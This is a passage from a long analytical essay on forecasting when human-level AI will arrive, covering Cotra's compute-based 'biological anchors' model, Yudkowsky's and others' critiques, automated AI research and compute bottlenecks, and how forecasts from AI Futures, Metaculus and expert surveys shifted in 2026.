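1. The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Both have grown about threefold a year, so they set it at 1.
2. The second quantity is the proportional increase in research effort from one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
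3. The third is the number of index points that come from better algorithms. They put it at 6.5 for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, assuming that a gain in efficiency is worth as much as the same gain in training compute.

The second quantity therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% per point. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic staff estimated that its Claude models made them about four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped with engineering work. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, which is below the 15% threshold.

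The true figure is probably lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, and labor is only one input to research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which examines an earlier Anthropic report, also warns that such surveys rarely get well-calibrated answers. But the threshold is also uncertain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess, the return to research rises to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, so Anthropic's self-reported gain would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues also expect the gain per point to increase as models improve.

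Other figures from the laboratories point to rapid automation, though these are also self-reported. According to Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, Anthropic says the share of its R&D work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Anthropic also compared its models with its researchers at choosing the next step in a project. Its Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models it released in 2025.

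More AI labor doesn't necessarily speed up progress proportionally. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic. METR found a different limit when it had AI agents speed up the training of a small language model. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% improvement. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but a run had nearly stopped making progress after a few thousand dollars. That was one agent's run on one task, so it is weak evidence of how far newer systems would get.

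### The case for a compute bottleneck

Even a very large automated workforce would have to test its ideas. Some techniques work in small models and fail in large ones. Others are useful only at scale, such as reasoning training, which Epoch AI says would probably have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2. Chan and colleagues accept that software alone can't produce runaway progress if experiments have to grow along with the largest models. They call the evidence for that condition mixed, because researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments and might get better at it.

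Training compute could be a second bottleneck. If most past efficiency gains came from scale-dependent innovations, a company with a fixed amount of training compute would miss much of the benefit of new ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula, capability = min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help until A reaches T, and after that capability doesn't improve until the company gets more training compute.

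They also give the best reply to this argument. Researchers may have found algorithms that work well at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year, which gave them little reason to look for algorithms that make the most of a fixed amount. The past link between compute and algorithms would then partly reflect what researchers were trying to do. Automated researchers with no new chips would have a strong reason to look for algorithms that make the most of the compute they had.

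Epoch AI's author leans toward thinking the bottlenecks are strong but doesn't rule out an acceleration. He gives about a 15% chance that, once AI research is automated, software efficiency will improve by five orders of magnitude in a year. Better training data might be one way around the bottlenecks, if AI systems can build practice problems for their successors without much larger training runs.

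Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations of progress with fixed compute and human labor. Progress sustained its own acceleration in 49% of them, though he says this is not a probability. His model leaves out bottlenecks from experiments and training compute, so it can't be used to estimate how likely they are to stop the process. He also assumes that software accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizons, a figure he takes from Whitfill and colleagues. In their model, compute produces that software progress, so that progress would fade if compute stopped growing. Tadepalli instead models it as the work of researchers, which means AI researchers could keep it going. The 46% figure is consistent with both models, so it doesn't show whether software progress would continue without growth in compute.

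This matters most for the later dates in the slowdown forecast. Whitfill and colleagues expect that by 2033 AI will complete month-long tasks half the time. Systems that can handle tasks of a week or more would come first, and developers would presumably use them for AI research. If those systems can get around the shortage of compute, AI will reach the month-long level before 2033; otherwise, the slowdown could delay AI about as much as the model predicts.

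## What if scaling current methods leaves something out?

The forecasts so far treat a new idea as a reduction in the compute needed, which a forecaster can include in a trend. Some critics think human-level AI depends on ideas whose effect nobody can express as an amount of compute. If they are right, a forecaster could know exactly how fast compute will grow and still be unable to predict when human-level AI will arrive.

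### Yudkowsky's 2021 essay

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known version of this argument in December 2021, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He wrote the essay in response to Cotra's report, as a series of imaginary conversations. In one of them, set in 1988, he argues with an imaginary Moravec, who has calculated when a supercomputer will match the brain and expects strong AI at about that time, around 2010. (The real Moravec's dates for human-level AI were later and less definite.)

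This Moravec admits that his brain estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand, but says that would shift the date by only ten years. Yudkowsky replies that he has estimated the wrong quantity. The date depends on three things:

1. how much computing power is available each year
2. how much people know each year about building a mind
3. how much computing power it takes to build one at each level of knowledge

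Moravec had a graph of available computing power, but nobody had a graph of knowledge or of the computing power AGI would require. As knowledge grows, the required computing power falls, and at some point the available hardware will be enough. Yudkowsky thinks this is a good reason to expect AGI eventually, but nobody can predict when from the growth of available computing power alone.

Moravec could answer that the brain at least shows roughly how much computation a mind needs, but Yudkowsky rejects this too. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. That prediction seems absurd because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. He thinks comparing the number of operations they perform would seem just as absurd if we understood equally well how brains and future AI systems use computation.

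Scott Alexander gives his own example in *Biological Anchors*, his 2022 review of the dispute. A Victorian scientist wants to predict when ships will travel through space. The moon travels through space, so he takes its diameter as the threshold and puts it at 350 kilometers, about a tenth of the real figure. The largest ship of 1858 is 200 meters long, and ships double in length every 18 years, so he predicts they will reach space in 2052. Ship length is easy to measure, but spaceflight depended on rockets.

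Cotra had replaced Moravec's threshold with one for training compute. Yudkowsky thought her threshold had the same problem, because it assumed the methods of her own time. In 1988, programmers typically wrote an AI program and then ran it, so Moravec had no reason to count a huge training phase. By 2007, many researchers wanted programs to learn from large amounts of data, but they still couldn't get better results just by training a bigger network. A winning entry that year in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, combined 107 models. A threshold calculated for any of these methods would have become irrelevant when researchers moved to the next one. Yudkowsky expected the same to happen to thresholds based on deep learning, the training of large, many-layered neural networks. He wrote that if AGI arrived in 2040, its developers would have used "some route that you don't know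 how to take".

Cotra's model includes algorithmic progress, so Yudkowsky checked what her rate implied about the past. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every two to three years, someone using only methods from before the transformer should be able to match GPT-2 with about twice its compute, and someone using 2006 methods should be able to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute.

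Even the lowest estimate of the transformer's value, about sevenfold, supports his claim about GPT-2. The claim about Go is harder to check without testing older programs on AlphaGo's hardware. Even a 77-fold gain, Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for the transformer in 2017, is only about 40 times what the trend predicts. Effective compute has been measured growing 10.7-fold a year, and at that rate it grows 40-fold in about a year and a half. A forecast that assumes steady growth can therefore miss jumps of this size and still be useful over decades, provided that extra compute can make up for the missing idea.

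### Why he expected AI sooner

Yudkowsky thought a missing idea was a reason to expect AGI sooner, not later. Researchers look for the cheapest and fastest route, and they rarely forget what they have learned. If deep learning would take until the 2050s to produce AGI, somebody would probably find a better method first. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander summarizes the argument as saying that AGI comes before 2050, either because deep learning pays off quickly or because a new method replaces it.

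Yudkowsky also gave a version of the argument for people who insist on biological comparisons. In 1960, the only known way to build AGI with an unlimited computer might have been to rerun evolution, which he put at 10^43 operations. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, had since reduced that by about ten orders of magnitude. He expected better methods to keep lowering the requirement toward the computation needed to run a single brain.

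In the essay, a character who represents Open Philanthropy objects that Yudkowsky can't call Cotra's estimate uninformative and also say that it is too late. Yudkowsky concedes that the objection has some merit. He replies that the biological estimate provides very little information about when AGI will arrive, and that he expects it sooner for other reasons. He declined to name a median year. His criticism of Cotra therefore doesn't establish an earlier date, which depends on his separate judgment about how quickly researchers find new methods.

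That judgment could be wrong in the other direction. In *Biological Anchors*, Alexander pointed out that deep learning might be unable to produce AGI, in which case finding the right insight could take decades or centuries. The next method might also need more compute than deep learning, just as deep learning needed more than Moravec imagined. Alexander considered this a strong reply because, on his reading, Moravec had expected AI too early. Yudkowsky still thought new methods would, on balance, bring AGI sooner.

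### The defense from Open Philanthropy

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Cotra had never assumed modern machine learning would produce TAI. He quotes a passage in which she considers unrelated methods. Her model estimates when developers could afford to train an enormous network, which is one route to TAI. Somebody might get there sooner by a cheaper route, so in principle her probabilities should be too low. She also saw reasons they might be too high, so she treated them as a rough central estimate.

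Cotra expected her model's error to change direction over time. She thought the model overestimated the chance of TAI by a near year such as 2025, because developers might have enough compute before they had the right data or had tested their systems properly. She thought it underestimated the chance of TAI by 2075, because researchers would probably have found an entirely different path by then.

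Karnofsky thinks the calculation gives a soft upper bound on the wait. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he said he found the method useful despite agreeing with most of the criticisms he had heard. The bound holds only if something fairly close to current methods works, given enough compute and decades of further improvement. Karnofsky thought this was probably true.

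Yudkowsky mostly expected that the GPT design, scaled up to Cotra's estimate for a human-sized model, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, perhaps at the level of a GPT-4. GPT-4.5 is some evidence against this, since it performed at least as well as the scaling trend predicted. But nobody is known to have trained a network anywhere near the size in Cotra's calculation. The strongest recent models also rely on reasoning training, so their success doesn't show what the plain GPT design could do.

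Karnofsky also answered the comparison with watts. He would take a forecast based on power use seriously if AI systematically improved as it used more power, and if it had shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's power use. AI would also need to have begun to succeed at tasks like vision and speech as its power use came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's, and there would have to be no better measure available. He thinks compute roughly meets these conditions. This is a good reason to prefer compute to watts, but it rests on a correlation among past systems, which might not continue up to human level.

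Karnofsky thought a dramatically different approach to AI was a real possibility, but he saw no reason to be confident that one would emerge by 2040. Deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs of the previous decade, and neural networks had been serious contenders throughout the history of AI. Researchers may have changed methods more often before 2012 because they were making less progress. His own median for TAI was about 2060, so his defense of deep learning did not rest on expecting it to succeed soon.

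Yudkowsky was also suspicious of how forecasters choose their dates. The writer Charles Platt observed that AI forecasts always put strong AI 30 years away, and in 2020 Cotra's median was about 30 years away. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts don't fit this pattern closely. A commenter who ran a regression on them agreed that the fit was poor, though it improved when he arbitrarily removed every prediction later than 2100. Even if forecasters do favor comfortable dates, that would be a reason to distrust their choice of inputs, but it wouldn't show whether 30 years is too long or too short.

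### Do new methods follow compute?

Other researchers replied to Yudkowsky in online comments, which Alexander collects in *Biological Anchors*. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, argued that researchers generally develop new methods once they have enough compute to experiment with them. Compute had grown by many orders of magnitude and research labor by only a few, so he thought compute should be central to a forecast.

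Vanessa Kosoy objected that some old methods seem hopeless at any scale. She asked whether chatbots like Eliza, a 1960s program that turned a user's words into scripted replies, could ever compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu answered that more compute improves each algorithm within a certain range, beyond which the returns fall steeply. A new algorithm may be only a little better than an older one within the older one's range. Its main advantage is that it keeps improving with more compute after the older one has stalled.

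According to Xu, new methods let performance keep rising with compute, which explains how a trend could stay smooth while researchers replaced the underlying algorithms. Kosoy found it suspicious that one smooth relationship would hold across very different algorithms. Charlie Steiner added that software often adapts to hardware, but that this doesn't make software predictable. Software advances could still change the compute needed for AGI by more than 20 orders of magnitude.

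Paul Christiano, who advised Cotra on her report, used chess to show that the relative importance of hardware and software depends on the target. The program Fritz won the 1995 world computer chess championship. A team could have won it while spending about 50 times less on compute with modern algorithms, or well over 1,000 times less with modern hardware, so hardware seems to matter more. But if the target is a chess program as strong as those of 2015, software matters more, because the old algorithms basically can't scale that far.

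Human-level AI is beyond what existing systems can do, so it resembles the 2015 program more than the 1995 one. A forecaster who knows how much compute current methods saved at past levels of performance still doesn't know whether those methods can reach a higher level. Shulman's argument is a reason to think researchers are more likely to find a replacement if current methods stall, but it doesn't establish how soon after the compute becomes available they would find it.

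### Do reasoning models count as a new method?

In 2026, Alexander judged that no change of method of the kind Yudkowsky predicted had occurred since Cotra's report. He saw only two accelerations in the long-term trends. The growth of training runs sped up around 2010, which Cotra already knew. The growth of time horizons sped up around 2024, with the first reasoning models. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* he calls this interesting but too small to count. He had expected something more like the invention of the airplane, which nobody could build in 1900 but people could by 1920.

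Alexander therefore credits both Cotra and Yudkowsky. Cotra's bet on smooth, measurable progress has mostly proved right so far, and he calls Yudkowsky's either-or reasoning "basically on the mark" because deep learning seems to be succeeding early. But AGI has not arrived, so it is too soon to say that either of Yudkowsky's alternatives has come true.

There is a good case for treating reasoning models as another way to use compute. They are still transformers trained with gradient descent, and the reinforcement learning used to train them is decades old. Their gains came partly from using more compute in post-training and on each answer, which fits Sutton's advice to favor search and learning. Epoch AI thinks reasoning training would probably have been wasted on a model like GPT-2, in line with Shulman's account that methods become useful once there is enough compute.

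One could also call reasoning models a new method, because they learn from the success of their own attempts as well as from what people wrote. After they appeared, training compute became a worse guide to ability, as comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 shows. Yudkowsky warned about this kind of failure, since a threshold based on one way of using compute may not apply to another.

We can roughly estimate the effect of the change from Epoch AI's capabilities index. Since September 2024, the best models have gained 8 more points a year on the index than models without reasoning, or 16 more points over two years. At Cunningham and colleagues' conversion rate, that equals about a 12-fold increase in efficiency or training compute. This is close to Epoch AI's separate estimate that the new techniques replaced about nine tenths of the pre-training compute.

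A 12-fold gain equals about one year of growth in effective compute, which supports Alexander's claim that it is too small to overturn a forecast covering 12 orders of magnitude. But no one could have made this estimate before the models existed. Cotra could not have predicted from her 2020 inputs that reasoning training would work, or that it would arrive in 2024.

Yudkowsky also set a much lower bar for a new method than Alexander's airplane. He said that even mixture-of-experts, which he called a relatively small change within deep learning, would make Cotra's calculation obsolete if it reduced the compute needed faster than the halving every two years that she assumed. Estimates of the gain from mixture-of-experts now range from twofold to 11-fold. Reasoning training and the threefold yearly progress that Epoch AI has measured both meet Yudkowsky's standard for overturning her calculation,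 but nothing since 2020 meets Alexander's.

The same record therefore supports Yudkowsky or Cotra, depending on what counts as a change of method. A forecast depends more on whether extra compute could have replaced the new idea. For reasoning models, it seems that about an order of magnitude more compute could have, so their case doesn't show what would happen if AI needed an idea that compute can't replace.

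### What might still be missing

Yann LeCun, who developed some of the first convolutional networks, calls current language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, Alliancy reported in September 2026 in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. If he is right, the date of human-level AI depends on when somebody makes a different method work.

Most late forecasts now come from people who share this view. Alexander writes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that current forecasts range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and that later ones come from people who expect the current approach to fail. Cotra's 2020 forecast of a date in the 2050s assumed that the approach would work. But people who expect it to fail don't all expect a long wait. Sutton doubts that language models are enough, yet he gives a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2030.

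The missing piece people usually propose is continual learning, the problem Sutton and Javed are working on. Kokotajlo adds learning from less data. Someone who thinks scaling is enough could reply that a model can keep notes on its work, or that developers can regularly retrain it on what its copies have done. If those workarounds work as well as human learning on the job, developers won't need a new insight.

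Results from 2026 only partly bear on this. If Anthropic is right that AI now does 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision, systems can do a lot of valuable work without continual learning in Sutton's sense. But neither that figure nor METR's time horizons measures whether a system gets better at a job over several months, as a new employee does. To find out, a tester would have to compare the system's work in its first week with its work in a much later one, without the developer retraining it in between. Epoch AI's trial of six models on its own work comes closer to such a test, but the models could have fallen short for reasons other than a lack of continual learning, such as careless mistakes.

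The missing piece might also be data. One commenter on Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argued that GPT-3's developers were lucky because people had already written an enormous amount of text for it to learn from. No comparable supply exists for many harder tasks. Another commenter replied that a company spending $10 billion on a training run could spend $1 billion to pay 2,000 professionals $100,000 a year for five years to create the data. The first commenter agreed that money can buy translations or labeled video, but thought that creating useful data for the hardest tasks might itself be a research problem. If so, a larger budget would not be enough, and the forecaster would again have to guess when researchers will solve it.

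### Sooner or later than the trend

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander says that uncertainty about a forecast means AGI could arrive either earlier or later than predicted. Yudkowsky similarly argues against treating doubt as a reason to push the date back, using an extreme case. Someone might say that because people have gone 50,000 years without building AGI, the median wait should be another 50,000 years. This seemingly modest estimate implies roughly a 99% chance of no AGI in the next 1,000 years, which is a very confident claim.

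Whether a missing insight brings the date forward or pushes it back depends on when scaling alone would have succeeded. Suppose that researchers have a 4% chance each year of finding a new method that reaches the target immediately. (The figure is invented, and there is no good way to measure the real one.)

| When scaling alone would succeed | Chance that a new method comes first | Median wait |
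|---|---|---|
| In 5 years | 18% | 5 years |
| In 25 years | 64% | 17 years |
| Never | Certain, given enough time | 17 years |

If scaling would take 25 years, the possibility of a new method shortens the median wait by eight years. Yudkowsky held roughly this position in 2021, when Cotra's median was about 30 years away. The corrected forecasts are now for about 2030, which leaves researchers little time to find a better method first. Doubt about current methods therefore now delays the expected date more than it brings it forward. If scaling never succeeds, there is a 36% chance of waiting more than 25 years.

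A forecaster who doesn't know which case is true has to combine them. If scaling has a 70% chance of succeeding in five years and a 30% chance of never succeeding, the median is still five years. But there is an 18% chance that a new method succeeds sooner, and an 11% chance that the wait lasts more than 25 years.

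## How wide should a compute-based forecast be, and how much weight should it get?

Cotra estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by the early 2030s and a 78% chance by 2100. Two of her critics thought she was overconfident even with a range this wide.

### Barnett and Hobbhahn

In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who estimated the compute behind past innovations) called her report the most useful he had seen, but doubted it should make anyone much less uncertain. She gives some probability to compute thresholds anywhere from 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP. Before 2020 he had thought AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and the report barely changed his mind.

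A simple calculation supports him. If someone in 2020 had expected AI to take 10 to 100 years and spread their probability evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, their median would have been about 32 years away, in 2052, the same as Cotra's. That person would have learned very little about the date from her report, though they would have learned a lot about what the date depends on. Barnett agreed that the report was a useful answer to Hanson, who expected AI to take centuries, but few people he knew had assigned much probability to such a long wait.

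A wide range of possible thresholds matters less when effective compute grows quickly. Effective compute would take 65 years to grow by 26 orders of magnitude at 2.5-fold a year, roughly the rate Cotra assumed, but 25 years at the measured rate of 10.7-fold. Barnett's complaint is therefore weaker now than when he made it, provided the fast growth continues. One commenter on his post doubted that it could, because the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years while the world economy takes perhaps 25 years to double. On those trends, by about 2080 one factory would cost as much as the world produces in a year. Another commenter replied that factories have also become more productive, which has kept the cost per chip fairly steady.

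Barnett objected mainly that Cotra used single best guesses for hardware prices, algorithmic progress and spending, so the final dates didn't reflect her uncertainty about them. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn (2022) called the model overconfident for the same reason and thought the rates should also change over time. He put his own numbers into the model, then gave a separate overall view that allowed for wars, pandemics and other things the model omits.

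| Forecast | Doubling time of algorithmic efficiency | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 2 to 3.5 years | 2032 | 2052 | 2085 |
| Cotra's model with Hobbhahn's inputs | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 2025 | 2036 | 2052 |
| Hobbhahn's overall view | 1.3 to 1.6 years | 2028 | 2041 | 2058 |

Oddly, his own range is much narrower than the one he criticized, with 30 years between his 10% and 75% dates, compared with 53 between Cotra's. He assumed faster algorithmic progress and a lower threshold, which moved the late dates earlier by more than the early ones, and the extra uncertainty he added by hand widened the range by only three years. By December 2023 he had moved his median to 2030 or earlier, close to the early end of the range he had given the year before.

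Both critics also expected hardware to improve more slowly than Cotra did. Barnett thought the price of computation would halve every three to four years, or more slowly, and saw about an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic. On Epoch AI's dashboard, the price has recently been halving in less than two years. Hobbhahn withdrew his objection after accounting for the low-precision arithmetic and specialized circuits that AI training uses. Both were right that the rate was uncertain, but they adjusted Cotra's estimate in the wrong direction.

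Alexander writes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. He thinks that if she had used distributions for the growth rates, a formal sensitivity analysis might have shown that algorithmic progress was crucial and left more room for early dates. A commenter made a similar point in response to Barnett, who had concluded that the corrected forecast should be wider and later.

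### Uncertain growth rates

An invented example shows how much the growth rates can matter. Suppose developers are 5 orders of magnitude short of the threshold, physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and algorithms improve either tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, or at the rate at either end of its 80% range. The last column repeats the calculation for a gap of 12 orders of magnitude.

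| Yearly algorithmic progress | Orders of magnitude gained per year | Years to close a gap of 5 | Years to close a gap of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.86 | 5.8 | 14.0 |
| 10-fold | 1.56 | 3.2 | 7.7 |
| 50-fold | 2.26 | 2.2 | 5.3 |

The low and high growth rates are each a factor of five away from the best guess. With the smaller gap, the low rate delays the date by 2.6 years, while the high rate brings it forward by only one. A symmetrical range of growth rates therefore produces a range of dates that extends further on the late side.

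The range also widens with the size of the gap, from 3.6 years to 8.7. Fixed rates were a bigger problem in 2020, when the gap was probably larger, than they would be in a forecast made close to the threshold. But even with the larger gap, uncertainty about algorithms spreads the dates over less than a decade. To get a range of several decades, a forecaster has to doubt the threshold, expect growth to slow sharply, or allow that compute may not be enough.

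### If compute is not enough

Suppose that compute will be sufficient in year 6, but there is a 40% chance that AI also needs one further insight. Researchers could find it at any time from now on, at a steady rate of 5% a year. (These numbers are invented too.) If they find it before year 6, it causes no delay. From year 6 on, the chance that the target system has still not arrived is:

0.4 × e^(−0.05 × t)

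Here t is the number of years from now. In year 6 this comes to about 30%, so there is a 70% chance that the system has arrived and the median is still year 6. The 90th percentile is the year in which the formula falls to 10%:

t = ln 4 ÷ 0.05 = 27.7 years

A 40% chance of needing an insight therefore leaves the median unchanged but moves the 90th percentile from year 6 to about year 28.

The calculation assumes that the forecaster knows the rate of discovery, but nobody does. Suppose that the rate, r, is itself uncertain, with an exponential distribution whose mean is still 5%. Low rates are then the most likely, though high ones are possible. The density of this distribution is 20 × e^(−20r). Averaging the chance of no discovery, e^(−rt), over all possible rates gives:

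20 ÷ (20 + t)

The chance that the system has not arrived by year t is now 0.4 × 20 ÷ (20 + t). It falls to 10% when 20 + t equals 80, so the 90th percentile is year 60. The average rate is the same as before, but the wait at the 90th percentile has more than doubled.

| Percentile | Rate known to be 5% | Rate uncertain, with a mean of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | year 6 | year 6 |
| 90th | year 28 | year 60 |
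| 95th | year 42 | year 140 |
| 99th | year 74 | year 780 |

Statisticians call the second distribution fat-tailed, because the chance of a very long wait shrinks slowly. With a known rate, the chance that the insight is still missing halves every 14 years, however long researchers have already been looking. With an uncertain rate, each year without success is evidence that the insight is hard to find, so the expected rate falls from 5% now to 2.5% after 20 years of failure and 1.25% after 60. Year 780 shows how strongly the far end of the distribution depends on an assumption that no data can support, and nobody should take it seriously as a prediction. The second distribution has an infinite average wait, so percentiles are the only sensible way to describe it.

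By the same formula, a forecaster who is 90% sure of arrival within ten years, with a discovery rate known to be 5%, has to think the chance of needing a further insight is below about 16%. Someone who agrees with Sutton or LeCun about language models can't accept a chance that low.

Some forecasters use their judgment to push back the late tail of a forecast more than its median. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Lifland moved his model's median date for an automated coder back by less than two years, but he moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. The AI Futures Project explained in a reply to a reader that the tail also stretches because compute and research staff will grow more slowly in later years, so the same uncertainty about how far AI still has to go covers more years.

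### An insight that lowers the threshold

New ideas can also bring the date forward. On his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky gives the example of an algorithmic breakthrough, perhaps inspired by neuroscience, that removes the need for massive amounts of trial and error.

To add this to the example, suppose that developers start 5 orders of magnitude short of the threshold and close the gap evenly over the six years. Each year there is also a 5% chance that someone finds a way to cut the threshold 100-fold. Developers would then need to gain 3 orders of magnitude in total, which takes 3.6 years. The chance that someone finds it by then is about 16%. The chance that the system arrives by year 3.6 is lower, about 11%, because in some cases AI also needs the other insight. The 10th percentile therefore moves from year 6 to year 3.6, while the median stays at year 6 and the 90th percentile at year 60.

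The early end of the forecast moves by about two years and the late end by more than 50, because nothing can arrive before the present. A more powerful breakthrough would hardly move the early end further. Even if it cut the threshold 10,000-fold, the 10th percentile would move only to about year 3.3, since somebody still has to find the breakthrough first. But the two years matter, because anyone preparing for the system would lose 40% of the available time.

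In 2025, Redwood Research thought that most ways for AI to fully automate its own research before 2028 involved a fairly large breakthrough that would break the trend. Some forecasters now think the trend has broken.

### What AI Futures forecast in 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI Futures model, has revised its forecast dates several times in 2026. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two alternatives to METR's time horizons for estimating how much effective compute an automated coder needs.

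The first is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the group extrapolates the uplift minus 1 and assumes that this quantity keeps doubling at a steady pace:

months to arrival = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median guesses were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. With these values, the formula gives 21 months, or May 2028. The result depends heavily on the current uplift. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the low end of a METR study, as something like a lower bound, and starting from that value moves the date to the spring of 2030. If the uplift starts at 2 but doubles every three and a half months, the automated coder arrives in November 2027.

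The second new anchor is the revenue of the leading AI company. According to the AI Futures Project, this revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The group extends that relationship and guesses how much a company would earn when it first had an automated coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on how much of its compute a company uses to serve customers and on its profit margins.

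The three anchors gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident because he had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would produce. But the same few people chose the inputs for all three anchors, and they acknowledged that they might have favored their existing views without noticing. The anchors also share one forecast of growth in effective compute, so an error in that forecast would affect all of them.

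Each forecaster combined the methods in a weighted mixture, with most of the weight on uplift. A mixture pools the simulations from every method, so if one method gives 2028 and another gives 2040, both dates remain in the result. Averaging the two dates would give 2034, which neither method supports. Halstead still found the model's output too confident, so he lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and the chance by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

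### The November revision

On November 5, METR published a report on Anthropic, after four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

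They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given even odds of one before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. The new date rests on several calculations:

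| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only the model's simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing speedup from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | late 2027 |
| Extend staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |

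The dates fall within about a year and a half of each other, but they largely depend on information about a single company. Outsiders can't check much of it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report because it said the evidence could help competitors. Staff may also overestimate their own speedup.

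February 2027 is the least convincing date in the table because it comes from simulations to which the model had assigned a very low probability. If METR is right, the model was wrong about something important, and Lifland and colleagues could not reach a strong conclusion about what. The surviving simulations may match the speedup for the wrong reasons, in which case they are a poor guide to what happens next.

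The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He agrees that dates should move earlier but thinks some people are overreacting. He also thinks much of the evidence was available months ago. If he is right, the jump in November partly corrects forecasts that had moved too slowly. Either way, a median that moves by about three years in three months suggests the August distribution was too narrow.

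### Panels, markets and surveys

Other groups give much later dates, though often for a different event. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about AGI, defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI exists before 2100. Assuming it does arrive before then, the experts' median date was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Because of that assumption, the experts' answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and even odds some years later.

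On July 26, 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus listed forecasts of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weaker target requires a single system to pass a version of the Turing test, do well on two written tests and learn an old video game. The stronger one requires a longer Turing test, high scores in knowledge and programming, and the ability to assemble a model car. Slow progress in robotics could therefore delay the second date even if AI were already doing most office work.

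The research group AI Impacts regularly surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences and in a leading journal. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest results, which were published in September but came from answers given in December 2024. The 1,580 respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked instead when it would be possible to automate every occupation, they gave a date of 2098.

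| Forecaster | Target | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | None | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | None | 2042 |
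| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI above the 90th percentile in non-physical occupations | Arrival before 2100 | 2047 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | The same | Arrival before 2100 | 2050 |
| AI Impacts survey, December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | None | 2098 |

Differences in definition don't explain the whole spread. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. That target is close to the expert panel's, yet the two forecasts are more than 20 years apart. The condition on a deliberate slowdown could explain a few years of the gap, but most of it is a disagreement about how fast AI will improve.

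### Surveys and base rates

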